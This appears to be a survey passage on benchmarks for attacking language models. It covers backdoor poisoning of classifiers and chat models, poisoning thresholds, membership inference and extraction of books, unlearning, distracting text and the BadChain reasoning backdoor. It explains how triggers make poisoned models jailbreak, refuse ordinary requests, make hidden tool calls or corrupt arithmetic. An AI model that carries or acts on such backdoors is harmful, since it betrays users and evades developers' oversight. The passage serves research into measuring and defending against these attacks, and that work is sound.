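| ONION | 81.43% | 85.55% | 89.68% | 77.71% | 76.11% | 91.48% |
| IMBERT | 67.17% | 83.40% | 92.37% | 79.79% | 67.88% | 92.75% |
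| TextGuard | 60.24% | 86.47% | 88.35% | 82.25% | 54.14% | 87.27% |
| W2SDefense | 27.25% | 90.48% | 17.61% | 79.78% | 3.34% | 93.95% |
| BeDKD | 1.79% | 90.60% | 1.27% | 81.97% | 0.81% | 93.52% |

BeDKD has the lowest ASR on all three datasets, but its lead varies widely. Its ASR is 25 points lower than W2SDefense's on SST-2 but only 2.5 points lower on AG News, a difference of about 144 of the 5,700 eligible items. W2SDefense also has slightly better clean accuracy on AG News, though it used much more clean data there (8,000 items).

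The results also depend heavily on the trigger, which the averages obscure. Both insertion attacks had an ASR of 100% on every dataset before any defence. A fixed string that appears only with one label is about the easiest pattern for a classifier to learn, so these attacks always succeed and can't be used to compare how hard different classifiers are to poison. They are also relatively easy to remove. On AG News, IMBERT reduced the ASR to about 12% for both, but left it above 93% for the other four attacks. A defence tested only against fixed words or sentences can therefore look far more effective than it is.

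Some of BeDKD's results look too good. On OLID, the repaired classifier gets about 19% of ordinary posts wrong, yet its ASR against the rare-word trigger is 0.00%. A classifier that ignored the trigger would still mistake some offensive posts for inoffensive ones, so its ASR would be above zero. The most likely explanation is that the last stage of training taught the classifier to treat the trigger as a sign that a post is offensive. If so, anyone could use the trigger to get a harmless post flagged. Adding the trigger to inoffensive posts would test this, but Wu and colleagues' measures don't cover that case.

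Their results table also seems to contain an error. For the GPT-3.5 paraphrase attack, ONION, IMBERT and TextGuard each have the same figures on SST-2 as on OLID, to two decimal places. The SST-2 figures are probably wrong, because they put ONION's clean accuracy at 67.91%, far below its results against the other attacks. This affects the SST-2 averages of these three baselines, but not those of BeDKD or W2SDefense.

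Wu and colleagues don't give a poisoning rate for the main results. In a separate experiment on OLID, BeDKD reduced the average attack success rate to about 1.3% at poisoning rates of both 5% and 10%. None of the six attacks is adaptive.

### From topic labels to generated text

Researchers studying text backdoors used to choose their own attacks, poisoning rates and measures, which made their results hard to compare. In 2022, Ganqu Cui and colleagues released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for running attacks and defences under common settings. It made comparisons fairer, but it was built around classifiers. The team grouped attacks by whether the attacker releases a poisoned dataset, a pretrained model or a finished classifier. They also wanted researchers to report whether poisoned text looks natural and keeps its meaning, in addition to the ASR and clean accuracy.

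A model that writes text can do more harm than a classifier that mislabels news stories, and its behaviour is harder to score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to text-generating models in *BackdoorLLM*, with more than 200 experiments. They kept SST-2 and AG News for classification and added general instructions, harmful requests from AdvBench and mathematics problems.

They fine-tuned chat models on data poisoned in five ways and tested whether a trigger could produce four outcomes. One was misclassification of sentiment. In sentiment steering, the trigger makes the model write positively or negatively about a subject. In targeted refusal, the model refuses an ordinary request, and in jailbreaking it complies with a harmful one. The table shows how often two of the models behaved as the attacker wanted when the trigger was present. The figures for poisoned models are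 averages over the five poisoning methods.

| Outcome | Llama-2-13B, unpoisoned | Llama-2-13B, poisoned | Mistral-7B, unpoisoned | Mistral-7B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment misclassification | 56.72% | 97.53% | 51.10% | 98.20% |
| Sentiment steering | 1.27% | 57.23% | 1.13% | 53.33% |
| Targeted refusal | 0.13% | 90.12% | 0.25% | 85.28% |
| Jailbreaking | 15.79% | 89.83% | 83.21% | 88.88% |

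Unpoisoned models are an essential control, because a poisoned model's attack success rate (ASR) alone can greatly overstate the effect of the poisoning. On sentiment misclassification, the unpoisoned models already have an "ASR" of over 50%, probably because the test includes reviews whose correct label is the target. Mistral-7B complied with 83% of the harmful requests before it was poisoned and 88.88% afterwards, so the backdoor added less than six points.

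Success at misclassification is also a poor guide to success at changing generated text. On Mistral-7B, all five methods had an ASR of at least 91% for misclassification, but their ASRs for steering ranged from 9.28% to 92.30%. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, misclassification was the most widely successful type of backdoor, while steering failed completely at 7 billion and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B resisted misclassification, with an ASR of 2% to 15%, but was the most susceptible to a backdoor that turned off its refusals. A method's ASR on AG News therefore doesn't establish whether it would work on a chat model.

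### Whether the share or the number of poisoned items matters

Most papers describe the attacker's resources as a percentage of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says that earlier work usually kept this rate at 5% or lower because an outsider can influence only a small part of the data and doesn't want the developer to notice. But for a model trained on much of the public web, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text.

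*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that as few as 100 planted examples could make a model treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. The examples belonged to tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, which developers include when they train a model to follow instructions.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), so larger models saw far more clean text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models, three for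 each combination of settings.

Gibberish has no class label, so the researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a backdoor as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by over 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect was much the same even when the share was about 20 times smaller.

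Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data directly. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR.

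If this also holds for classifiers, a poisoning rate means little without the size of the training set. The table shows how the number of poisoned items at a given rate varies with that size.

| Training set | Items | 1% of the items | 250 items as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 120,000 | 1,200 | 0.21% |
| SST-2, phrases | 67,349 | 673 | 0.37% |
| OLID | 13,240 | 132 | 1.9% |
| SST-2, sentences | 6,920 | 69 | 3.6% |

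An attack may work when 1% of AG News's training data is poisoned but fail at the same percentage on the sentence version of SST-2 because 1% of AG News is 17 times as many examples. Success at 5% also doesn't show that an attacker would need to poison 5% of a larger dataset. Papers should therefore report the number of poisoned examples along with the percentage, and vary that number and the amount of clean data separately.

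However, 250 is not a universal threshold. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than an AG News item, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that cause an AI agent to make hidden calls to software tools, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this behaviour needed more of them than gibberish did.

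The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. Clean data did little to prevent the backdoor, but it helped confine the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger. This is another reason to report behaviour without the trigger alongside the ASR.

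Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from the first round of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. More training on clean text did weaken their language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that very small amounts of poison can produce a more complicated behaviour. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. This doesn't contradict the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters most, because the experiment used only one training run per setting and a lower rate on the same data also means fewer poisoned documents.

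### Fake news and triggers the attacker doesn't insert

Fake-news detection resembles AG News in its short texts and simple scoring, but it also gives someone a reason to attack. A backdoored detector could let a particular false story through or suppress a true one. In *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a backdoor attack on 10,663 items about COVID-19 labelled real or fake. They also used larger datasets for detecting misinformation and for distinguishing Democratic from Republican political statements.

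Some researchers argue that an attacker who distributes a model usually can't insert a trigger into the text that other people later give it. Their attack instead uses a claim as the trigger, so the classifier makes the attacker's chosen mistake whenever a text contains that claim. This is a good objection to the usual AG News test, but it doesn't apply to every attack on a fake-news detector, because someone who writes false stories can put a trigger in them. A claim is a more useful trigger when other people repeat the story in their own words.

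In this threat model, the attacker trains the whole classifier, which gives much more control than adding some items to a dataset. Song and colleagues group similar claims, choose a group and reverse the labels of its training examples. They measure success by counting how many held-out sentences from the same group the classifier gets wrong.

On the COVID-19 data, a version of the attack without one of its training steps changed the classifier's decision on 82.23% of the targeted sentences. Clean accuracy was 97.02%, compared with 97.04% for an unpoisoned BERT. An alternative that used words as triggers had a higher attack success rate, 95.47%, but reduced clean accuracy to 86.98% because those words also appear in unrelated news. A rare nonsense word used as a trigger in AG News doesn't cause that problem, so a test with one can't measure how precisely an attack hits its target.

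The more realistic trigger leaves far fewer test items. AG News provides 5,700 whichever class is the target, whereas Song and colleagues had 287 targeted test sentences for 54 groups of claims, or about five per group. They trained a separate classifier for each group, so the overall ASR is fairly informative but the result for any single claim is not. Only seven of the 54 groups were fake news, so the experiment mostly tested whether an attacker could get true stories rejected and provides less evidence about getting false ones accepted.

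## Books (BookCorpus, Books3, BookMIA) and tests of what a model has memorised

To test what a model has memorised, researchers try membership inference or extraction on a finished model, without first altering its training data as they would for a backdoor test. They use the same methods to look for contamination, meaning test items in the training data. Books are a common choice for these tests because each one provides thousands of passages, several developers trained models on known collections of books, and authors have sued over this use of their work.

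### BookCorpus and Books3

Yukun Zhu, Ryan Kiros and colleagues built BookCorpus for a 2015 paper on matching books with their film versions. They downloaded 11,038 free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. The collection has about 985 million words, and they described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. Google later used it to train BERT.

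Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the BookCorpus files and wrote the missing documentation in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. They found only 7,185 different books. The other 3,853 files are copies, because the files are sorted into genre folders and many books appear in more than one. 98 files are empty, and 655 are shorter than the supposed minimum of 20,000 words, which suggests that some of their text is missing. About a quarter of the collection is romance.

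The duplicate books in BookCorpus matter in a test of memorisation because models memorise repeated text more readily. If a researcher split the files at random into a training half and an unseen half, about 1,680 books would also have a copy in both, so the unseen half would contain books the model had trained on.

The books in BookCorpus were free to download, but some carried notices forbidding redistribution. Bandy and Vincent found one such notice 111 times and a similar one 109 times, and by April 2021 at least 406 of the books were no longer free. On their website, Zhu and Kiros now tell visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the original files through a security hole in the site, which they reported. The usual substitute is BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 collection of 17,868 books from the same source, so two papers that name "BookCorpus" may have used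 different books.

Shawn Presser, who collected BookCorpusOpen, also released Books3 in 2020. It contains nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library, many of them by well-known authors and still in copyright. It became part of the Pile, a large public training set, and Meta trained its Llama models on Books3. The main host removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, but researchers were still using copies in 2025. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) mentions two US rulings that training on copyrighted material can be fair use, with significant limits. Those rulings do not settle whether a model that has memorised a book is an infringing copy.

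### From the loss to Min-K% Prob

The simplest membership inference attack flags texts with a low loss. For a text x of N tokens:

loss(x) = −(1 ÷ N) × sum over all i of log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1})

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The attacker needs these probabilities but not the model's parameters.

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. A nursery-rhyme pastiche will have a lower loss than a chemistry paper, so later attacks compare the loss with some measure of the text's difficulty:

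reference score = loss under the target model − loss under another model

zlib score = loss ÷ size of the text after compression

neighbourhood score = loss − average loss on slightly altered copies of the text

A low score counts as a sign of membership in all three.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K% Prob, which needs no second model. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The attack therefore ignores most of the text and averages the log-probabilities of only the k% least likely tokens:

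Min-K% Prob(x) = (1 ÷ E) × sum of log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) over the k% least likely tokens

E is the number of tokens in that group. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried several values of k and chose 20.

A model might give eight tokens of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.9 and the other two, perhaps a surname and a village, a probability of 0.01. It might give every token of another ten-token sentence a probability of 0.37. The average loss per token is about 1.0 for both, so the loss attack can't separate them. Min-K% Prob, which here averages the log-probabilities of only the two least likely tokens, gives the first sentence a score of −4.6 and the second −1.0, so the second looks more like training data.

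*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen texts made entirely of common words for training data, because such texts have no surprising tokens.

### Old books as members, new books as non-members

To test the attack on books, Shi and colleagues needed books that GPT-3 had trained on and books that it hadn't. OpenAI had not published the training data, so for members they used 50 books that, according to earlier research, ChatGPT had memorised. For non-members they used 50 books first published in 2023, after GPT-3's training. They drew 100 passages of 512 words at random from each book. These 10,000 passages make up the dataset now called BookMIA.

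Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.88 on these passages, compared with 0.84 for the loss and 0.5 for guessing. Shi and colleagues then applied the threshold that worked best on BookMIA to passages from 100 other books in Books3. Min-K% Prob flagged more than half of the passages in nearly 90% of those books, which they considered strong evidence that GPT-3 had been trained on Books3.

That may well be true, but the threshold separates old books from new ones, and every book in Books3 is old. BookMIA doesn't include old books known to be missing from GPT-3's training data, which would have shown whether the attack detects membership or age.

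### Telling the groups apart without the model

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages from old books and 1,000 from books published in 2023, and sorts them using only dates and names. A passage scores +1 if it names a character who was famous before 2023, such as Hermione or Gatsby. It scores −1 if it mentions a year after 2019 or a recent name such as TikTok or Covid. Any other passage scores 0.

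| Score | Old books (members) | New books (non-members) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 400 | 5 |
| 0 | 590 | 695 |
| −1 | 10 | 300 |

With these invented counts, the rule has an AUC of 0.78. Flagging only the passages that score +1 gives a true-positive rate of 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. By either measure, the rule would pass for a strong attack on a language model, even though it never queries one.

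Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran versions of this test on eight datasets. For BookMIA, they trained a simple classifier that only counts words on 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published attack. Some of this came from learning the names in particular books, since passages from one book could appear in both the training and test sets. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's books in the same set, the AUC fell to 80.3%, still far above chance.

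*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of membership inference on language models, reports an AUC of 0.937 on BookMIA with a similar classifier. The classifier separated the two groups of books by differences in style and formatting rather than by dates. Its most useful words included "upon" and the fragments "didn", "wasn" and "hadn", which come from contractions. Deleting every date and name would therefore not repair the dataset.

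A rule based only on dates does work on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages that Shi and colleagues built on the same principle. Its members are pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues extracted the dates in each page and called it a member if the latest was before 2023. This identified 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack and 94.7% for counting words.

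Members and non-members can differ even when they are matched by publication date. An earlier dataset from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, matched them by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910. Meeus and colleagues could still separate them almost perfectly because Gutenberg's standard opening and closing text had changed. After they removed the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.89. Books that went online later had fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

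Min-K% Prob may still detect more than a book's age. GPT-3 probably had memorised many of the BookMIA members, since they were chosen because ChatGPT remembered them. But an AUC of 0.88 is not evidence of memorisation when word counts alone do better. The choice of members is also a problem, because famous, heavily memorised books are easier to detect than the ordinary books most authors would want to ask about.

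### Results on random splits

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used the Pile's random split to test the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The models trained on one part of the split and not the other, so members and non-members differ only by chance. Five attacks, including the loss and Min-K% Prob, did little better than guessing. Apart from GitHub code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6 with any attack or model.

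Duan and colleagues also showed that the same attacks can appear to succeed if the non-members are chosen differently. The table gives AUCs for three choices of non-members, using Wikipedia text and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Attack | Random non-members | Random non-members with little overlap | Articles from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
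| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

All three columns use the same model. In the last column, the members come from articles written before March 2020, and the time gap between members and non-members raises the performance of Min-K% Prob from near chance to about the level Shi and colleagues reported on WikiMIA.

The middle column concerns overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appear somewhere in the Pile's training data, because people quote and repeat each other. An article can therefore be a non-member even though the model was trained on much of its wording. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUCs rose, but this filter selects unusual articles and so brings back a difference between members and non-members. They advise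 against building a benchmark this way.

They also blame the way developers train large models, which is usually to go through most of the training data about once. A text that appears once among billions or trillions of other tokens may leave little trace. Meeus and colleagues tested five newer attacks on a random split, and none did significantly better than chance.

### Whether a stronger attack would succeed

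The attacks in these tests use little compute, so their failure might only show that they are weak. The strongest attacks train many "reference" models, which usually takes too much compute when the target is a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text.

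Their attack, LiRA, trains each reference model on a random half of a fixed pool of texts. For any text, about half the reference models have therefore seen it and half haven't, which gives two distributions of losses. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the text and asks which distribution it fits better:

LiRA score = likelihood of this loss if the model saw the text ÷ likelihood if it didn't

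A score of 1 means the attacker can't tell whether a text was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for most tests because using 256 barely improved the result.

When the target model was trained on a standard amount of text once, the AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the data raised the AUC for a model with 44 million parameters from 0.620, with one pass through the whole dataset, to 0.744, with two passes through half of it. A book with several copies in the training data should therefore be easier to detect than one that appears once.

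Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 287 were not members, so someone who used those scores to accuse a developer of copying would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. No outsider has the access this attack needs: the developer's training recipe, a random sample from the same source and the money to train 128 models. The result is best read as a rough upper limit on how well cheaper attacks would work on models trained this way.

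Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 members. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So a model can behave slightly differently on a text it has seen without being able to reproduce it.

New methods still build on older ones. *Gap-K%* (2026) scores a text by how far the model's top prediction was from the actual next token. Its two benchmarks are WikiMIA and MIMIR. Duan and colleagues built MIMIR from the Pile's random split. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares its method with Min-K% Prob and a refinement of it, Min-K%++. On WikiMIA, counting words beats every published attack that Das and colleagues examined, so a further gain there is weak evidence of progress, and a gain on MIMIR is stronger evidence.

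### Held-out splits and copyright traps

A random split is the most direct fix, and it takes little effort if the developer sets some text aside before training. Pythia and a few other open models have one. Commercial developers rarely publish theirs, so an author can't use this method to test a particular commercial model. Meeus and colleagues recommend first checking any proposed split with a word-counting classifier. The classifier does no better than chance on most of MIMIR, but it reaches an AUC of 0.68 on MIMIR's GitHub code. An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring but doesn't prove the groups are alike, since a stronger classifier might find a difference.

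If no split exists, researchers can compare texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff. This reduces the difference in age but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a particular conference's file label.

Authors can also create their own random split by planting marker texts in their work, much as mapmakers used to draw a fictitious street to identify copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea. They used a language model to generate sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted one sequence, between 1 and 1,000 times, into each of several thousand out-of-copyright books. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sequences from the same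 generator that stayed out of the training data served as non-members, so the date of writing couldn't distinguish members from non-members.

Existing attacks on whole books barely beat chance on this model, and so did attacks on short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.748. Odd-sounding traps were easier to detect than fluent ones, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65.

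This is sound evidence about memorisation, but the traps add a lot of text. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, roughly doubling the length of the average book in the collection (about 98,000 tokens). That rules out printed novels, though a website could hide the traps from human readers while leaving them visible to software that collects training data. Developers also delete repeated passages before training, which might remove the traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes slightly varied copies to avoid this, but acknowledges that a developer looking for traps could still remove them. A trap also only works on models trained after the author plants it, which is too late for Books3.

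### Extracting books from open models

Extraction gives more direct evidence. If a model can continue a long, distinctive passage word for word, it must have stored the passage in some form. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models for this, using 200 books from Books3. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

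They took a window of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

p = p(x_51 | x_1 … x_50) × p(x_52 | x_1 … x_51) × … × p(x_100 | x_1 … x_99)

The calculation takes one pass through the model, which avoids generating thousands of continuations to look for a match. Long exact matches are very unlikely by default. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90% probability has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries.

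They then moved the window forward by 10 characters and repeated the calculation to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* needed about 27,000 windows. The result for a whole book is its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted 50-token continuation ÷ all characters in the book

For most of the books, coverage was below 2% even with Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, the two models that Cooper and colleagues describe in most detail. A few books had much higher coverage. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each column uses a stricter threshold for p than the one before.

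| Model | Book | Coverage, p ≥ 1% | Coverage, p ≥ 10% | Coverage, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

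All three models had trained on both books. These differences are almost invisible in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, which a developer could cite as evidence that memorisation is a rare fault, but it had memorised essentially all of Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

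Their controls are much better than BookMIA's. They ran the same procedure on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Neither test produced any extractable passages except copyright notices and famous quotations. The measure therefore has very few false positives, and the threshold could probably be lower.

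Extraction misses a great deal. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data, but extraction alone would give its author almost no evidence of that. High coverage also doesn't mean that an ordinary user will come across the text, because the researchers supplied 50 correct tokens before each continuation. And because half the books were hand-picked, the results can't be used to estimate what share of Books3 a model has memorised.

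In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had also extracted long passages of books from several commercial models.

### Removing a book from a trained model

Unlearning methods try to delete learned text from a trained model, so that a developer who has to remove a book can avoid retraining the model from scratch. Defences such as differential privacy, which researchers often test on small image sets, instead limit memorisation during training.

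It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Weijia Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to audit a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and found that it could still produce related copyrighted content. In 2024 Shi and another group of colleagues released MUSE, a benchmark that tests unlearning on two sets of text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They train a model further on the text, apply an unlearning method, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on that text.

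MUSE tests unlearning methods against six requirements. After unlearning, the model should not continue the removed passages word for word or answer questions about their content, and membership inference should not reveal that it was trained on them. The model should remain useful for other purposes, and the method should handle large deletions and successive requests.

The membership test uses Min-K% Prob but avoids much of the trouble with BookMIA by comparing the AUC for the unlearned model with the AUC for the model that never saw the text. Any difference in style between the forgotten and unseen passages should affect both models, so the comparison largely cancels it out. A difference in AUC in either direction counts as a leak, because an unusually low probability for a famous passage also reveals that someone tried to remove it.

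MUSE tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced word-for-word copying and knowledge of the content, but only one avoided a severe leak in the membership test. The methods also made the models less useful in general and handled larger or repeated deletions poorly.

A model that passes the first two tests may still contain the text in a form that is harder to extract. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearned models after storing their parameters at lower precision, which developers routinely do to save memory. Before this change, models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. At 4-bit precision, they retained 83%, without any deliberate attack.

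Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues made a related criticism of unlearning benchmarks in 2024, when they found that small, harmless changes to the questions in several popular ones brought back answers that the models seemed to have lost. Developers can also tune a method to a fixed set of questions. MUSE has a further limit, because its models learned the text in a short, late round of training. A book that appeared in many copies and quotations throughout a model's original training, as *Harry Potter* probably did for Llama 3.1 70B, may be much harder to remove.

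## Arithmetic word problems (AQuA, GSM8K) and attacks on reasoning

An arithmetic word problem has one correct answer, so a short program can check the model's reply. Researchers use these problems to test whether irrelevant text confuses a model, whether a backdoor can corrupt its reasoning, how much a jailbreak reduces its accuracy, and whether a developer can stop others from using a model's written reasoning to copy it. Most of these tests use GSM8K. AQuA is older and larger but appears less often.

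### How people wrote the problems

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) built AQuA by collecting 34,202 multiple-choice questions of the kind found in graduate admission tests and paying crowd workers to write another 70,318 similar ones. Each question has five options and a written explanation of the solution, called a rationale. One question asks for the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both kings (1 in 221).

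Some workers changed little except the numbers, so AQuA contains many near-copies. Ling and colleagues removed copies of the held-out questions from the training set by hand. Their paper describes 100,949 training questions and 250 test questions. The released files have 97,467 for training, 254 for validation and 254 for testing, which add up to the 97,975 that Chen and colleagues list. A standard test therefore uses only 254 questions, and random guessing would get about a fifth of them right.

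Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, criticised AQuA for its repetitive questions and poorly checked explanations. They hired contractors to write GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and has a numerical answer, and none are multiple-choice. The team told the contractors not to reuse settings or templates and measured how similar the problems were, which makes GSM8K a useful baseline for measuring repetition in other datasets, including lists of harmful requests.

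Checking only the final number misses cases where a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A checking program may also reject a correct answer if an attack has changed the answer's format.

### Adding irrelevant text

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, leaving her with 22. If an attacker adds that her brother is 41 years old, the answer is still 22, so a model that now gives a different answer has failed on an adversarial example. We can be much more certain that this label is still correct than that a film review's label is still correct after an attacker replaces its adjectives.

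*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a dataset of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant information added. The additions made the models of the time far less accurate. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did generating several solutions and taking the most common answer.

Irrelevant context still distracts later models. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of related quantities, which let them control exactly what irrelevant material each problem contained. This material led models to choose the wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, even on kinds of problem not in the training data.

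In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues looked for sentences that cause errors whatever the problem is, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. They searched for these sentences using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then tried them on DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason at length before answering. R1 became at least three times as likely to answer incorrectly.

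That is a large relative effect, but if a model normally gets 1.5% of problems wrong, tripling its error rate still leaves it with 95.5% right. If an attacker tries three sentences on each problem and counts any wrong answer as a success, the researcher should also give the model three attempts at the original problem, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes fail by chance.

### Backdoors in step-by-step reasoning

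In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows a model a few solved problems with every step written out, and the model solves a new problem the same way. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in these examples. Unlike the backdoors tested on AG News, this one needs no access to the training data or the model's parameters.

Some of the examples contain a trigger in the question and, in the solution, an extra step that multiplies the answer by 2.1. When a new question contains the trigger, the model tends to add the same step. For the baker's problem, it would answer 46.2 instead of 22.

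Xiang and colleagues used GSM8K and five other reasoning datasets, but not AQuA. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) for responses that include the extra step and follow it to an altered answer. They also reported a separate figure for responses that give exactly 2.1 times the correct answer. The table shows GSM8K results for a trigger made of a few punctuation marks.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt, no trigger | ASR | Exact target answer |
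|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49.6% | 45.8% | 65.7% | 32.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 59.3% | 58.8% | 89.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2% | 69.0% | 79.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | 91.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% | 89.0% |

The last column also depends on arithmetic skill, because a model that can't find the correct answer can't multiply it by 2.1. Multiplying the ASR by the ordinary accuracy gives 32.6% for Llama 2 and 88.5% for GPT-4, very close to the measured figures. The backdoor therefore seems to work about equally often on problems a model can and can't solve.

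The attack depends on the extra step. When the poisoned examples had a trigger and a changed answer but no step connecting them, the ASR on GSM8K was below 5% for every model.

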